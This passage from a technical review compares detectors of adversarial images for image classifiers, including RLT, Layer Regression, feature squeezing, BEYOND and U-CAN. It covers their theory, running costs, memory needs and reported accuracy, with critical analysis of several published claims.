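The primes may not work as intended. With a multiplier of 10,000, one step on the 0–255 pixel scale is about 39 units, and neighbouring primes below 10,000 are never more than 36 apart, so any change to an 8-bit pixel value also changes the rounded value. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that typical attacks change pixels by more than the rounding can absorb. They also report almost the same accuracy, 95.4% to 95.7%, for multipliers from a thousand to a hundred million. At a hundred million, rounding moves a value by at most about two millionths, so the second space is practically identical to the original pixels.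 However, replacing the primes with uniform, logarithmic or Fibonacci rounding cut accuracy from 94% to about 62%. Those schemes may have used much coarser steps, which could explain the drop, but otherwise the two results are hard to reconcile.

### What the guarantee guarantees

Kaul and colleagues describe their work as the first rigorous theory of when detection must succeed. They derive an upper limit U on the mismatch between the two neighbourhoods of a clean image, and a lower limit L on the mismatch for an attacked one. If L is greater than U and the detector estimates the mismatch accurately enough, a threshold between U and L separates clean images from attacked ones without error.

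However, the theorem's lower bound on the gap is the largest of three values: L − U, a similar difference with the roles of clean and attacked images reversed, and zero. When both differences are negative, the theorem guarantees only that the gap is at least zero, which is true of the gap between any two numbers.

The gap is positive only when L exceeds U, which is a demanding condition. The radius of a clean neighbourhood has a limit in each of the two spaces, and R is the sum of those limits. With eight neighbours, U is 3.5 × R². L is at most 0.5 × (g − D)², where g is the difference in distance between the attacked image's nearer and farther neighbours in the embedding space, and D is the width of its neighbourhood in the rounded space. L can therefore exceed U only if g − D is more than about 2.6 times R.

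The paper also states that the guaranteed gap grows with the square of the attack's size, but this does not follow from its own formulas. The guaranteed value of g is the gap for the clean image, minus twice the distance the attack moves the embedding, minus 2 if the label changes. If the clean gap is 5 and the label changes, the guaranteed value is 2 when the embedding moves by 0.5, 1 when it moves by 1, and 0 when it moves by 1.5. A stronger attack therefore weakens the guarantee. The assumption behind the growth claim doesn't support it, because it sets an upper limit on the average distance an attack moves the embedding, and the claim would need a lower limit.

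Other assumptions limit the result further. One supporting bound requires the attacked image to keep the same nearest neighbours in the embedding space, although the detector relies on attacks moving images towards another class. The theory also covers a threshold on one distance between local neighbourhoods, whereas the working detector applies an SVM to six numbers. The case for using the detector therefore depends on the experiments. It was still 84% to 90% accurate against attacks by someone who knew its design but not the secret bits.

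### Time and memory in practice

Kaul and colleagues measured the running costs of seven detectors on CIFAR-10:

| Detector | Seconds per image | Main memory (GB) | GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing (compares the answer with that for a smoothed copy) | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| MagNet (tries to reconstruct the input) | 0.012 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| MetaAdvDet | 0.105 | 3.30 | 0.00 |
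| Expected perturbation score (tests many altered versions) | 0.115 | 0.20 | 11.80 |
| Fujitsu detector | 0.120 | 0.62 | 2.04 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.141 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| BEYOND (compares altered copies through an outside encoder) | 0.152 | 2.00 | 0.60 |

The Fujitsu detector takes 120 milliseconds per image. Requests in the invented service from the previous section take 50 milliseconds, so adding the detector would more than triple the time per request. Kaul and colleagues recommend it for uses where assurance matters more than very low delay.

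The times in the table depend as much on the implementations as on the methods. The Mahalanobis score needs only a few million multiplications per layer for ten classes and embeddings of about 500 numbers, so there is no obvious reason for it to take longer than a search for neighbours followed by a Gromov–Wasserstein comparison. A more efficient implementation could change the ranking.

### How much memory the samples need

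Yun and colleagues calculated the size of a reference set relative to the model it protects. Their example uses ResNet-110, a small image classifier with 1.73 million parameters, and embeddings of 1,024 numbers each. Some detectors also store a table of links between samples, and a full table has two entries for every pair, one in each direction.

| Stored embeddings | Values | Multiple of ResNet-110 | Values with a full table of links | Multiple of ResNet-110 |
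|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.02 million | 0.59 | 2.02 million | 1.17 |
| 5,000 | 5.12 million | 2.96 | 30.1 million | 17.4 |
| 40,000 | 41.0 million | 23.7 | 1.64 billion | 948 |

The last row comes from 40,000 × 1,024 = 40.96 million values for the embeddings and 40,000 × 40,000 = 1.6 billion for the links. At four bytes per value, the embeddings take 164 MB, and the embeddings and links together take about 6.6 GB. The classifier itself takes 7 MB. A detector such as DkNN stores embeddings from several layers, so it needs more embedding values: 123 million for three layers of this size.

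The 1.64 billion figure is a worst case, because few designs need every link. Storing an identifier and a distance for only the ten nearest neighbours of each sample takes 800,000 values, instead of 1.6 billion for all the links. LNG needs only the links in the graph around the current input. Yun and colleagues list LNG at 8.33 million parameters, about five times as many as ResNet-110, but don't state whether this includes the stored samples.

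Compression can also shrink the embeddings. Storing each number in one byte instead of four cuts 164 MB to 41 MB. Product quantization splits each embedding into short pieces and replaces each piece with the index of the closest entry in a list of typical pieces. With 64 pieces of 16 numbers and 256 typical entries for each piece, an embedding shrinks from 4,096 bytes to 64. All 40,000 then take 2.6 MB, plus 1 MB for the lists, which is about half the size of the classifier. But the distances become approximate. This may matter little to DkNN if the neighbours' labels stay the same, but LID depends on the ratios between distances, so an operator would have to recheck its accuracy after compressing.

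Approximate search saves time but not memory, because the detector must still store every embedding, plus a small index. An exact search compares the input with all 40,000 embeddings, which takes about 41 million multiplications. If the operator sorts the embeddings into 200 equal groups in advance and the detector searches only the five closest to the input, it makes 200 comparisons with group centres and 1,000 with group members, or about 1.2 million multiplications. However, this search may miss some true neighbours. At this scale, even the exact search needs less arithmetic than the detector by Yun and colleagues, which takes 491 million operations, so approximate search is worthwhile mainly with millions of samples or many layers.

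The size of the protected model matters just as much. Yun and colleagues tested a MobileNet classifier with 0.8 million parameters and a RepVGG classifier with 8 million. The same 41 million values equal 50 times the parameter count of the MobileNet classifier and about 5 times that of the RepVGG classifier, but only about 0.6% of that of a language model with 7 billion parameters.

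## How can a network's own layers reveal an attack?

In the DkNN example, an altered photograph of a dog still had dogs as neighbours in the early layers but mostly cats in the last one. A detector can check for that mismatch without storing any photographs if it has learned which early embeddings normally go with a given late embedding. It can learn this from benign images alone, because when their last-layer embeddings are typical of cats, their early embeddings are too.

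Yun and colleagues built their detector on this idea. They posted the paper in May 2025 and published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The detector combines two scores into one, called RLT. Recovery Testing (RT) checks whether the earlier layers match the last one, and Logit-layer Testing (LT) checks how stable the classifier's answer is.

### Early layers or late ones?

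Earlier researchers found that attacks are easier to see in deeper layers. Chen (2018) observed that the embeddings of an original image and its attacked copy differ more with depth. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) describes a detector with a separate autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, trained on each of several layers. The deepest layers best separated attacked images from normal ones.

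*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) seems to contradict this by tracing the weakness to the early layers. Retraining only those layers was necessary and sufficient to make a network robust. The two findings are compatible if early layers let a small change through and later layers amplify it. The paper also reports that after adversarial training, attacked images produce embeddings that resemble benign ones. A detector that relies on layers may therefore have less signal to use when protecting an adversarially trained classifier.

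### The few-large-shifts hypothesis

Yun and colleagues go further than "deeper is worse". They propose that an attack makes the representation change sharply at a few transitions between layers, while the change stays about the same size at the others. To measure this, they compare an image with its altered copy at each stage of the network:

dₖ = ‖zₖ(altered) − zₖ(original)‖² ÷ Dₖ

Here zₖ is the embedding at stage k and Dₖ is the number of values it contains, so dₖ is the average squared change per value. The method then calculates how much d grows, relative to its size, from each stage to the next. The figures below are invented and use a simple ratio for the growth.

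| Stage | Change from random noise | Growth | Change from an attack | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.001 | | 0.001 | |
| Early layer | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.002 | 2 |
| Middle layer | 0.003 | 1.5 | 0.004 | 2 |
| Late layer | 0.004 | 1.3 | 0.120 | 30 |
| Class scores | 0.006 | 1.5 | 0.240 | 2 |

Both changes start at the same size, but the attack grows thirtyfold at one transition. That transition accounts for 30 of the 36 units of growth, or 83%.

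The test covered twelve pairs of dataset and model, with two ResNet and two VGG classifiers for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Yun and colleagues measured growth under benign changes (random crops, horizontal flips and random noise) and set a bound for each transition at the mean plus three standard deviations. Growth exceeded the bound at one or more transitions in 3.57% of benign changes and 87.51% of attacks. The share was 99.94% for PGD, 93.91% for FGSM, 79.75% for AutoAttack and 76.43% for CW.

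| Dataset | Benign changes over a bound | Attacks over a bound | Share of an attack's growth at its largest jump | Most common place for the largest jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.3–4.4% | 90–98% | 63–90% | Last embedding to class scores |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.4–3.1% | 82–84% | 51–80% | Between the last two blocks of layers |
| ImageNet | 3.7–4.6% | 82–86% | 53–78% | Last two blocks (ResNet); pixels to first block (VGG) |

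The ranges cover the four classifiers. On average, the largest jump accounted for 70% of an attack's growth. If the growth were spread evenly over the seven or eight transitions, each would account for 12% to 14%, so the growth is concentrated.

Random noise is the fairest benign change to compare with an attack. An attack starts from a tiny change to the pixels, whereas flipping an image changes them a lot, which leaves less room for relative growth later. None of the three benign changes exceeded the bounds more than 9% of the time for any classifier. The gap between attacks and benign changes is too wide for flips and crops alone to explain.

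In the ImageNet VGG classifiers, the largest jump usually came at the first step, which doesn't fit the older view that early layers stay intact. In all four CIFAR-10 classifiers, it usually came between the last embedding and the class scores, a step that Recovery Testing doesn't cover.

The test also requires the original image, which a deployed detector never has. The detector receives only one input and has to estimate what its layers should look like. The two scores are ways of making that estimate, and they could fail even if the hypothesis is true.

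### Recovery Testing

Before launch, the operator trains a small network Rₖ for each chosen layer k to reconstruct that layer's embedding from the last embedding, z_L. Training uses unlabelled benign images and minimises the squared error. The last layer has discarded much of the image's detail, so the reconstruction can't be perfect, but the errors for benign images should stay within a predictable range.

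For a new input, Recovery Testing has four steps:

1. Run the classifier as usual and keep the embeddings of the chosen layers.
2. Rebuild each one from the last embedding and compute its error, eₖ = ‖zₖ − Rₖ(z_L)‖².
3. Convert the errors into shares with the softmax function, pₖ = exp(eₖ) ÷ Σ exp(eⱼ). The shares add up to 1, and a larger error gets a larger share.
4. Compute the score from how uneven the shares are and how large the errors are.

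With n layers, the score is:

RT = [ln n − H(p)] × ln(average error), where H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

H is the entropy of the shares. It reaches its maximum, ln n, when all shares are equal, so the first bracket is zero for perfectly even errors and grows as one layer stands out. Here is the calculation for two invented inputs and three layers:

| | Benign | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0, 2.1, 6.0 |
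| Shares | 33%, 37%, 30% | 2%, 2%, 96% |
| Unevenness, ln 3 − H | 0.0033 | 0.914 |
| Average error | 2.0 | 3.37 |
| Logarithm of the average | 0.693 | 1.214 |
| RT | 0.002 | 1.11 |

Tripling just one error raised the score almost five-hundredfold. If all three errors had risen together, to 6.0, 6.1 and 5.9, the unevenness would still be 0.0033 and the score only 0.006. The formula therefore scores large shifts much higher when they are confined to a few layers. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that an attack that disturbs many layers and the output at once could weaken their detector.

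The logarithm causes another problem because it is negative whenever the average error is below 1. Greater unevenness then lowers the score instead of raising it. For example, dividing all the errors in the table by ten gives 0.20, 0.21 and 0.19 for the benign input and 0.20, 0.21 and 0.60 for the attacked one. The scores become −0.00005 and −0.020, so the attacked input now has the lower score. Whether this happens depends partly on the scale of the classifier's embeddings, which is unrelated to attacks.

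When the detector combines RT with LT, it transforms the scores so that it responds to both unusually low and unusually high ones. It replaces each score with its rank among benign scores, converts the rank to the matching point on a standard normal curve, and squares the result. If −0.020 is lower than 99.9% of benign scores, it becomes −3.09, which squares to 9.5. A score higher than 99.9% of them becomes 3.09 and also ends at 9.5.

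The score can still, in principle, miss an attack. Errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.8 are extremely uneven, but their average is exactly 1, so the logarithm and the score are both zero. If some benign images have average errors above 1 and others below, their scores lie on both sides of zero, and this attacked image looks typical. If all benign averages are on the same side of 1, zero is at the edge of the benign range and the image still stands out. An operator can check in advance which case applies by looking at the benign errors.

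### What Theorem 1 proves

Yun and colleagues give a condition under which an attack must increase the reconstruction error at a layer. The argument is short. For the clean image, let m be the difference between the real embedding and the rebuilt one, and suppose that its length is at most ε. The attack moves the real embedding by a and the rebuilt embedding by b, so the new difference is m + a − b. By the triangle inequality,

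‖m + a − b‖ ≥ ‖a‖ − ‖b‖ − ‖m‖

If ‖a‖ is greater than 2ε + ‖b‖, the right-hand side is greater than ε, and the attacked image has a larger error than the clean one.

It remains to limit b. Yun and colleagues assume that the small network is "flat", meaning that when its input moves by some distance, its output moves by at most α times that distance, with α much less than 1. The sufficient condition is then:

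shift at layer k > 2ε + α × shift at the last layer

If ε is 1 and the attack moves the last embedding by 20, the layer must move by more than 4 when α = 0.1 and by more than 12 when α = 0.5. The paper attaches a probability to this result by assuming that attack shifts follow a distribution in which unusually small shifts are rare. That assumption is hard to justify when an attacker chooses the shift deliberately.

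The same inequality holds with a and b exchanged. If the rebuilt embedding moves by more than 2ε plus the movement of the real one, the error must also rise. This case seems to describe the altered dog photograph better, because its early layers still represent a dog while the last layer, and anything rebuilt from it, represents a cat. But this case requires a network that responds strongly to its input, and the theorem assumes the opposite.

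Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee detection, even when its condition holds. It compares an attacked image with its clean version, but the detector's threshold comes from other benign images, some of which may have larger errors. It also covers only the error at one layer, not the RT score, which can stay low when all the errors rise together. The theorem doesn't show that real attacks meet its condition.

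### Logit-layer Testing

Logits are the scores a classifier gives each class before converting them into probabilities. Recovery Testing cannot check them because there is no later layer from which to rebuild them. Logit-layer Testing instead alters the input slightly and measures how much the logits change compared with the embeddings.

The operator first trains a few image transformations, W, on benign images. Training looks for transformations that disturb the embeddings as much as possible while leaving the classifier's answer nearly unchanged. For a new input x, the detector runs the classifier on both x and the transformed image Wx, and computes three quantities:

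- H, the entropy of the class probabilities for x, which is high when the classifier is unsure
- Δℓ, the squared distance between the probabilities for Wx and a list with 1 for the class predicted for x and 0 for every other class
- Δz, the squared distance between the embeddings of x and Wx, averaged over the chosen layers

The score is:

LT = average over the transformations of ln(H × Δℓ ÷ Δz)

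The full formula also includes small constants that prevent division by zero and logarithms of zero. The next table leaves them out and shows three invented inputs to a two-class classifier, each with Δz = 0.5.

| Input | Probabilities for x | Probabilities for Wx | H | Δℓ | LT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.97, 0.03 | 0.098 | 0.0018 | −7.9 |
| Attacked, unsure answer | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.611 | 0.72 | −0.1 |
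| Attacked, very sure answer | 0.999, 0.001 | 0.998, 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000008 | −15.9 |

The second input is the kind LT is meant to catch. The attack has pushed the image just over the boundary between two classes, so a small disturbance pushes it back. In the third, the attack has pushed the image deep into the wrong class, and the answer is more stable than for a benign image. This makes LT unusually low, and only the later squaring can make such a low value count as suspicious.

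An early version of the paper has two theorems about LT, and both depend on the attacked image being near a boundary. According to Theorem 2, if an attack changes the answer but barely changes the embeddings, even a mild transformation can change the answer again. According to Theorem 3, the logits of an attacked image must therefore change more, relative to its embeddings, than those of a benign one. The step from Theorem 2 to Theorem 3 is weak because the trained transformation may not be one that changes the answer, and an image near a boundary can change class with only a tiny movement in its logits.

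In the test over twelve pairs, LT exceeded its upper benign bound for about 10% of CW inputs and 11% of AutoAttack inputs, but for only 0.01% of FGSM inputs and no PGD inputs. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, however, LT had an AUC of 97.50% on FGSM and 98.61% on PGD. The two sets of experiments used different classifiers and attack budgets. The discrepancy may have arisen because attacks with larger budgets made the classifiers assign very high confidence to the wrong class, as in the third row. In further tests by Yun and colleagues, LT did often get worse as the budget grew, while RT generally got better.

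LT can also detect some attacks that do not cause large jumps. Growth stayed within every bound for about 24% of CW inputs and 20% of AutoAttack inputs, and LT detected roughly 41% and 56% of these, respectively. On ImageNet, the inputs that only LT detected made up 19% to 29% of all CW and AutoAttack inputs, depending on the classifier, but on CIFAR-100 with VGG classifiers there were almost none.

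### Combining the two scores

After the conversion described above, the detector adds the squares:

RLT = (normalised RT)² + (normalised LT)²

A score above every benign score would have a rank of 100%, which corresponds to infinity on the normal curve, so the revised version limits the ranks. With 5,000 benign scores and a typical rule for assigning ranks, the highest possible value would be about 3.7, and all inputs beyond that point would count as equally strange.

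By Theorem 4, this sum, RLT, is greater than γ² if an attack pushes either normalised score beyond some value γ in either direction. This follows directly from the assumption. With γ = 1, the theorem guarantees only that RLT exceeds 1, whereas RLT averages 2 for benign inputs because each normalised score has an average square of 1.

If the two scores are independent for benign inputs, 5% of those inputs have an RLT above 5.99. With that threshold, an attack visible only in RT needs a normalised RT of at least 2.45 to be detected, which is higher than 99.3% of benign inputs. If the detector used RT alone and flagged only high scores, the attack would need to score higher than just 95% of them. Checking two scores for both high and low values therefore makes the detector less sensitive to each score.

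The CIFAR-10 results match this pattern. For Square, RT had an AUC of 85.38%, LT 97.47% and RLT 95.95%. For CW on ImageNet, RLT had 91.19%, slightly less than either RT or LT. The main benefit of combining RT and LT is protection against a bad result. On a MobileNet classifier for CIFAR-100, LT fell to 87.50% on PGD, but RLT stayed at 98.14%. An operator who cannot predict the attack will usually prefer this protection, even if it lowers AUC by a point or two on some attacks.

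### Which parts do the work?

Yun and colleagues removed one term at a time from each score and measured the average AUC over five attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Score | Term removed | Average AUC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT | None | 96.42% | |
| RT | Unevenness of the errors | 95.38% | −1.04 |
| RT | Logarithm of the average error | 86.40% | −10.02 |
| LT | None | 98.05% | |
| LT | Change in the answer (Δℓ) | 93.89% | −4.16 |
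| LT | Change in the embeddings (Δz) | 81.34% | −16.71 |
| LT | Entropy of the answer (H) | 80.19% | −17.86 |

In the RT rows, which are the most informative about the hypothesis, the size of the errors contributed about ten times as much as their unevenness. RT's success is therefore good evidence that attacks disrupt the normal relationship between layers, but it does little to show that the disruption must be confined to a few layers. A detector that used only the average error would perform nearly as well in this experiment.

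LT needs all its terms to detect some attacks but not others. Removing Δz lowered its AUC on AutoAttack from 99.60% to 50.01%, about the same as random guessing, but raised its AUC on CW from 97.08% to 99.29%.

The number of transformations hardly matters, since using one instead of four changed LT's average AUC by only 0.01 points. The choice of layers matters a little more. RT and LT can each skip the layers before a chosen starting point, and giving both the same starting point lowered RLT's average AUC by 0.83 to 1.33 points compared with the best separate choices. The largest loss on a single attack was 3.55 points, on PGD.

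### How small can it be?

Most of the 2.59 million parameters in the detector's add-on parts seem unnecessary. Yun and colleagues varied the depth and width of the small networks and measured AUC on CIFAR-100 under PGD. The next table lists sizes as multiples of the classifier's parameter count.

| Classifier | Largest detector: size, AUC | Medium detector: size, AUC | Smallest detector: size, AUC |
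|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 2.98, 99.84% | 0.38, 99.71% | 0.04, 99.63% |
| RepVGG | 1.42, 98.45% | 0.29, 98.34% | 0.07, 98.11% |
| ShuffleNet | 2.06, 96.07% | 0.52, 95.48% | 0.14, 94.56% |
| MobileNet | 1.89, 97.37% | 0.48, 96.07% | 0.07, 87.66% |

On ResNet-110, a detector with 4% as many parameters as the classifier performs within 0.3 points of the largest detector. Its roughly 74,000 parameters take up 0.3 MB at four bytes each. On MobileNet, shrinking the detector lowers performance by up to 9.7 points, as the share of pairs in which a benign image outscores an attacked one rises from 2.6% to 12.3%.

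Total parameter count doesn't explain the difference. A MobileNet detector with about 109,000 parameters reached only 89.27%, although it was larger than the smallest ResNet-110 detector. ResNet-110 has 56 layers to rebuild and MobileNet only 19, so perhaps averaging more crude reconstructions works better. An operator should measure the trade-off on their own classifier and on more than one attack.

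Using smaller networks can even improve detection. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, reducing the networks' depth from five layers to two raised RT's average AUC by 1.93 points. Nearly all of that gain came from the Square attack, for which AUC rose by 10.96 points, while AUC for PGD fell by 2.03 points. Yun and colleagues connect the improvement to Theorem 1, since simpler networks tend to be flatter.

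The design needs more adaptation for a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them together. For one such model, ViT-B/16, Yun and colleagues split each layer's output into pieces and trained 80 small networks to rebuild them, with a third as many parameters as the model. At a budget of 0.03, the AUC on CIFAR-10 was 95.14% for FGSM, 90.68% for PGD and 99.99% for CW. On CIFAR-100, it fell to 88.18% for FGSM and 84.54% for PGD. Detection carried over to the new architecture, but less well than between the four smaller classifiers, where the average over FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack was always above 97% on CIFAR-100.

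### Predicting forwards instead of backwards

*Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2025) reverses the direction. Its detector, Layer Regression, predicts a late embedding from early ones. It joins the middle 60% of the numbers from each of three layers into one list and passes it to a single small network. The score is the squared error between the predicted and actual embedding just before the output. As with Recovery Testing, fitting uses only clean data.

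The researchers explain their choice of layers as a compromise. The first layer hardly changes under attack, so a prediction from it should still describe the original image, but predicting the end of a deep network from its first layer is very hard. Predicting from a layer near the end is easy, but the attack has already changed that layer, so the prediction shifts with the target and the error stays small. A mixture of layers worked better than early or late layers alone.

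Across six classifiers and seven attacks, the average AUC was 99% on ImageNet and 97% on CIFAR-100. The lowest result was 85%, for one attack on a vision transformer. The same method averaged 93% on attacks against video classifiers and 99% on a speech recogniser. These scores come from a favourable selection, because Mumcu and Yilmaz tested only clean images that the classifier got right and adversarial images that it misclassified. When the attacker knew about the detector, AUC on one transformer was 78% to 81%.

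Layer Regression took 0.0004 seconds per image, while EPS-AD, a detector that tests many altered versions of each input, took 2.9998 seconds. The paper reports a speedup of 1.3 million times, but these figures give about 7,500. The difference is still large, as expected, since Layer Regression adds only a single small network.

Layer Regression also supports the above interpretation of the RT ablation. It has no term for unevenness and checks only one late embedding, yet it detects most standard attacks. Both detectors work because the relationship between early and late layers is predictable for benign images, and attacks break it.

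### The five demands

Section 2 listed five things that a detector can require. The layer-based methods compare as follows:

| Demand | Recovery Testing | Logit-layer Testing | Layer Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples for fitting | No | No | No |
| Benign data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Samples consulted for each input | No | No | No |
| Extra passes through the classifier | None | At least one | None |
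| Second model or hardware | Small add-on networks | No | One small add-on network |

RLT needs everything that RT and LT need. It stores no samples for comparison, but it does store two lists of benign scores for the ranking. With 5,000 scores each, the lists take about 40 KB, compared with 164 MB for the 40,000 embeddings in the previous section. The need for benign data is a bigger burden than storage, since Yun and colleagues used 40,000 images just to fit the CIFAR-10 detector.

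The entry "No" for adversarial examples applies only to fitting the detector. An operator can find the best starting layers for RT and LT only by testing the detector on attacks. An operator without attacks would have to choose the layers by a rule, and might lose about one point, the difference measured in the ablation.

The extra pass is the most compute-intensive part of running the detector. One transformation doubles the classifier's computation, and four multiply it by five. An operator without enough compute for this can use RT alone, which lowers the average AUC on the five CIFAR-10 attacks from 99.0% to 96.4%. Most of the loss is on Square, where AUC falls from 95.95% to 85.38%. This drop matters because Square is the only one of the five attacks that an outsider could run against a service without a copy of the model, since it needs only the classifier's outputs.

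Even without an extra pass, RT uses a little more memory than the classifier alone. The classifier normally discards each embedding once the next layer has used it, but RT keeps them all until the last layer has finished. The extra memory is trivial on a server but may matter on a small device.

All three methods have to be refitted if the operator replaces the classifier. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) keeps the part of a detector that assesses relationships between layers and retrains only the part that converts the new classifier's embeddings into a form the first part can use. On three image datasets, this gave a higher overall AUC than training a new detector from scratch, although training from scratch remained competitive when very little data was available.

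Their detector learns from both clean and attacked images, so reusing it reduces the labelled attacks and computation needed. Adapting it requires running every image through both the old and new classifiers. RT, LT and Layer Regression benefit less from such a transfer, because an operator can refit them with benign images alone.

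## Can extra passes or a second model replace stored samples?

Logit-layer Testing runs the classifier again on an altered copy of the input, and several other detectors use the same idea. An attacker tunes an image to exact pixel values, so an alteration that hardly affects a benign image may undo the attack. The detector can compare the input with its altered copy instead of with stored samples, so the operator has less to store and label but needs more compute.

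### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing (2017) is the simplest design of this kind. The detector simplifies the image by reducing the number of colour levels or by smoothing each pixel towards its neighbours. It then runs the classifier a second time and flags the input if the two outputs differ too much.

Suppose rounding reduces the 256 levels of each colour to 16, spaced 17 steps apart. A value of 120 then rounds to 119. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move the original value anywhere from 112 to 128. Values from 112 to 127 still round to 119, but 128 rounds to 136. Rounding therefore erases most small changes but enlarges a few.

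Here are invented outputs for two images:

| Image | Version | Cat | Dog | Truck | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign cat | Original | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | |
| | Squeezed | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Attacked dog | Original | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | |
| | Squeezed | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1.10 |

The total change is the sum of the absolute differences between the two rows, and it can be at most 2. If 95% of held-out benign images score below 0.40, a threshold of 0.40 gives a 5% false positive rate and flags the attacked dog image.

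Each type of squeezing adds one pass through the classifier. The method has no parameters to fit and needs benign images only for calibration, but its results vary widely with the attack and the classifier. Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, tested it on nine combinations of dataset and classifier. They report F1 scores, the harmonic mean of the TPR and the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial. At a budget of 8/255, the average F1 score was 90.9 for PGD, 84.4 for FGSM and 69.0 for AutoAttack. On one set of ImageNet photographs, the AutoAttack score was 98.9 with a vision transformer and 10.2 with a VGG classifier.

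With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a detector that flags everything scores 66.7, so 69.0 is a poor result. The 10.2 is suspicious because Mizrahi and colleagues chose the best threshold for each test, and a threshold low enough to flag everything would have scored 66.7. They may have tried too narrow a range of thresholds.

In Li and Shoukry's *KoALA* (2025), feature squeezing detected 100% of PGD attacks but only 5% of FGSM attacks at a budget of 2/255. In the tests by Mizrahi and colleagues, however, it had the best average of any method on FGSM, so an operator would have to test feature squeezing on their own classifier.

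### Fifty copies and an outside encoder

BEYOND, which He, Yang and colleagues (2024) presented in *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, uses many more copies and a second network. That network is a self-supervised encoder, which has learned from unlabelled images to produce similar embeddings for altered versions of the same picture. For each input, the detector takes five steps:

1. It makes 50 altered copies, for example by rotating the image or changing its colours.
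2. It runs the original and the copies through the encoder, which takes 51 passes.
3. It counts the copies that the encoder's own classification layer puts in the class the protected classifier chose for the original.
4. It counts the copies whose embeddings are close to the original's.
5. It flags the input if either count is too low.

Suppose the protected classifier labels an attacked image of a dog "cat", while the encoder labels 43 of the 50 copies "dog". Only 7 copies match the classifier's label, far fewer than for a typical benign image. The attacker designed the attack to fool the classifier, so it may have no effect on the encoder, but this check can still work.

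The embedding check works only if the attack affects the encoder. He and colleagues argue that altering the copies weakens the attack, so it moves their embeddings less than the original's. If the original's embedding moves by 10 and a copy's by 4, they end up at least about 6 apart. But if the copy's moves by 9.5, the argument guarantees a distance of only 0.5, which may be less than the usual distance between a benign image and its copies. Their assumptions require only that the copy's embedding moves less than the original's, so the proof doesn't guarantee a detectable gap.

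BEYOND needs no adversarial examples. Its encoder learns from unlabelled images, its classification layer learns from labelled clean images, and its thresholds also come from clean images. In the first version of the paper, He, Yang and colleagues (2022) reported results for four attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255. At a 5% false positive rate, BEYOND detected 83% to 93% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10, 86% to 92% on CIFAR-100 and 61% to 90% on ImageNet, depending on the attack.

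That version also lists 19.67 million parameters and 0.715 billion operations. The operation count appears to cover only one pass. A common version of ResNet-18, a classifier with about 11 million parameters, needs roughly 0.56 billion operations for one 32 × 32 image, so 0.715 billion is plausible for one pass through a slightly larger network. Fifty-one passes would take about 36 billion operations, some 74 times as many as the detector by Yun and colleagues and nearly as many as the 38.8 billion that the same table gives for large adversarially trained classifiers. Using fewer copies would require less computation, but detection improved with the number of copies up to about 50.

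An attacker who knows about BEYOND has to pass both checks. He and colleagues argue that these goals conflict, because changing the copies' labels requires a large change to the image, but keeping their embeddings close together requires a small one. In the 2022 tests, system robust accuracy under an adaptive attack was 88.38% at a budget of 0.01 and 5% FPR. It fell to 13.80% at 8/255, a budget about three times as large. The goals conflict only when the budget is small. An ordinary photograph of a cat passes both checks, so an attacker who can make an image enough like one can pass them too. System robust accuracy at 8/255 rose to 94.50% when BEYOND protected an adversarially trained classifier instead.

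### Auxiliary networks on the protected model

Mizrahi and colleagues' method, U-CAN, needs no extra passes. It attaches a small network to each of several layers of the protected classifier and leaves the classifier unchanged. Each small network reduces the number of dimensions in the layer's embedding, scales the result to a length of 1, and learns to place it near a centre for the image's class.

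Training uses labelled benign images and the ArcFace loss function, which enforces a margin between classes. Suppose an embedding is 40° from its own class centre and 60° from the nearest other centre. It is already closer to the right centre, but with a margin of 25° the loss function treats the 40° as 65°, so training keeps pulling the embedding towards its own centre. Benign images then form tight clusters, which is meant to make attacked images stand out.

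Mizrahi and colleagues say there are relatively few trainable weights but don't give the number. For ResNet-50, they attached 16 networks that each shorten an embedding to 512 numbers. If these networks sit on the outputs of the classifier's 16 main blocks, they have about 7.7 million weights in total, roughly 30% as many as ResNet-50 itself. Training ran for up to 1,500 passes through the data.

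However, U-CAN only improves embeddings, so it still needs a separate detector to identify adversarial inputs. Mizrahi and colleagues tested it with DkNN, which stores benign embeddings, and with deep neural rejection (DNR), which keeps some training samples because it uses support vector machines. U-CAN therefore doesn't replace stored samples in the forms tested. An operator could instead store only the class centres and measure each embedding's angle to its class centre, but the paper doesn't test this.

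| Detector | FGSM | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 72.8 | 86.4 | 80.7 | 78.7 |
| DkNN with U-CAN | 76.9 | 91.7 | 86.6 | 83.6 |
| DNR | 68.9 | 78.3 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| DNR with U-CAN | 79.7 | 95.1 | 88.3 | 85.8 |

These are average F1 scores at 8/255. The gains for DNR come mostly from cases where DNR alone failed. DNR scored 66.4 on PGD with a vision transformer on ImageNet photographs, no better than flagging every input, and U-CAN raised this to 98.9. But DNR already scored 99.4 on AutoAttack with ResNet-50 on the same photographs, and U-CAN lowered this to 92.6. All the scores are optimistic because Mizrahi and colleagues picked the best threshold for each attack, which an operator without adversarial examples cannot do.

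### Two measures on one embedding

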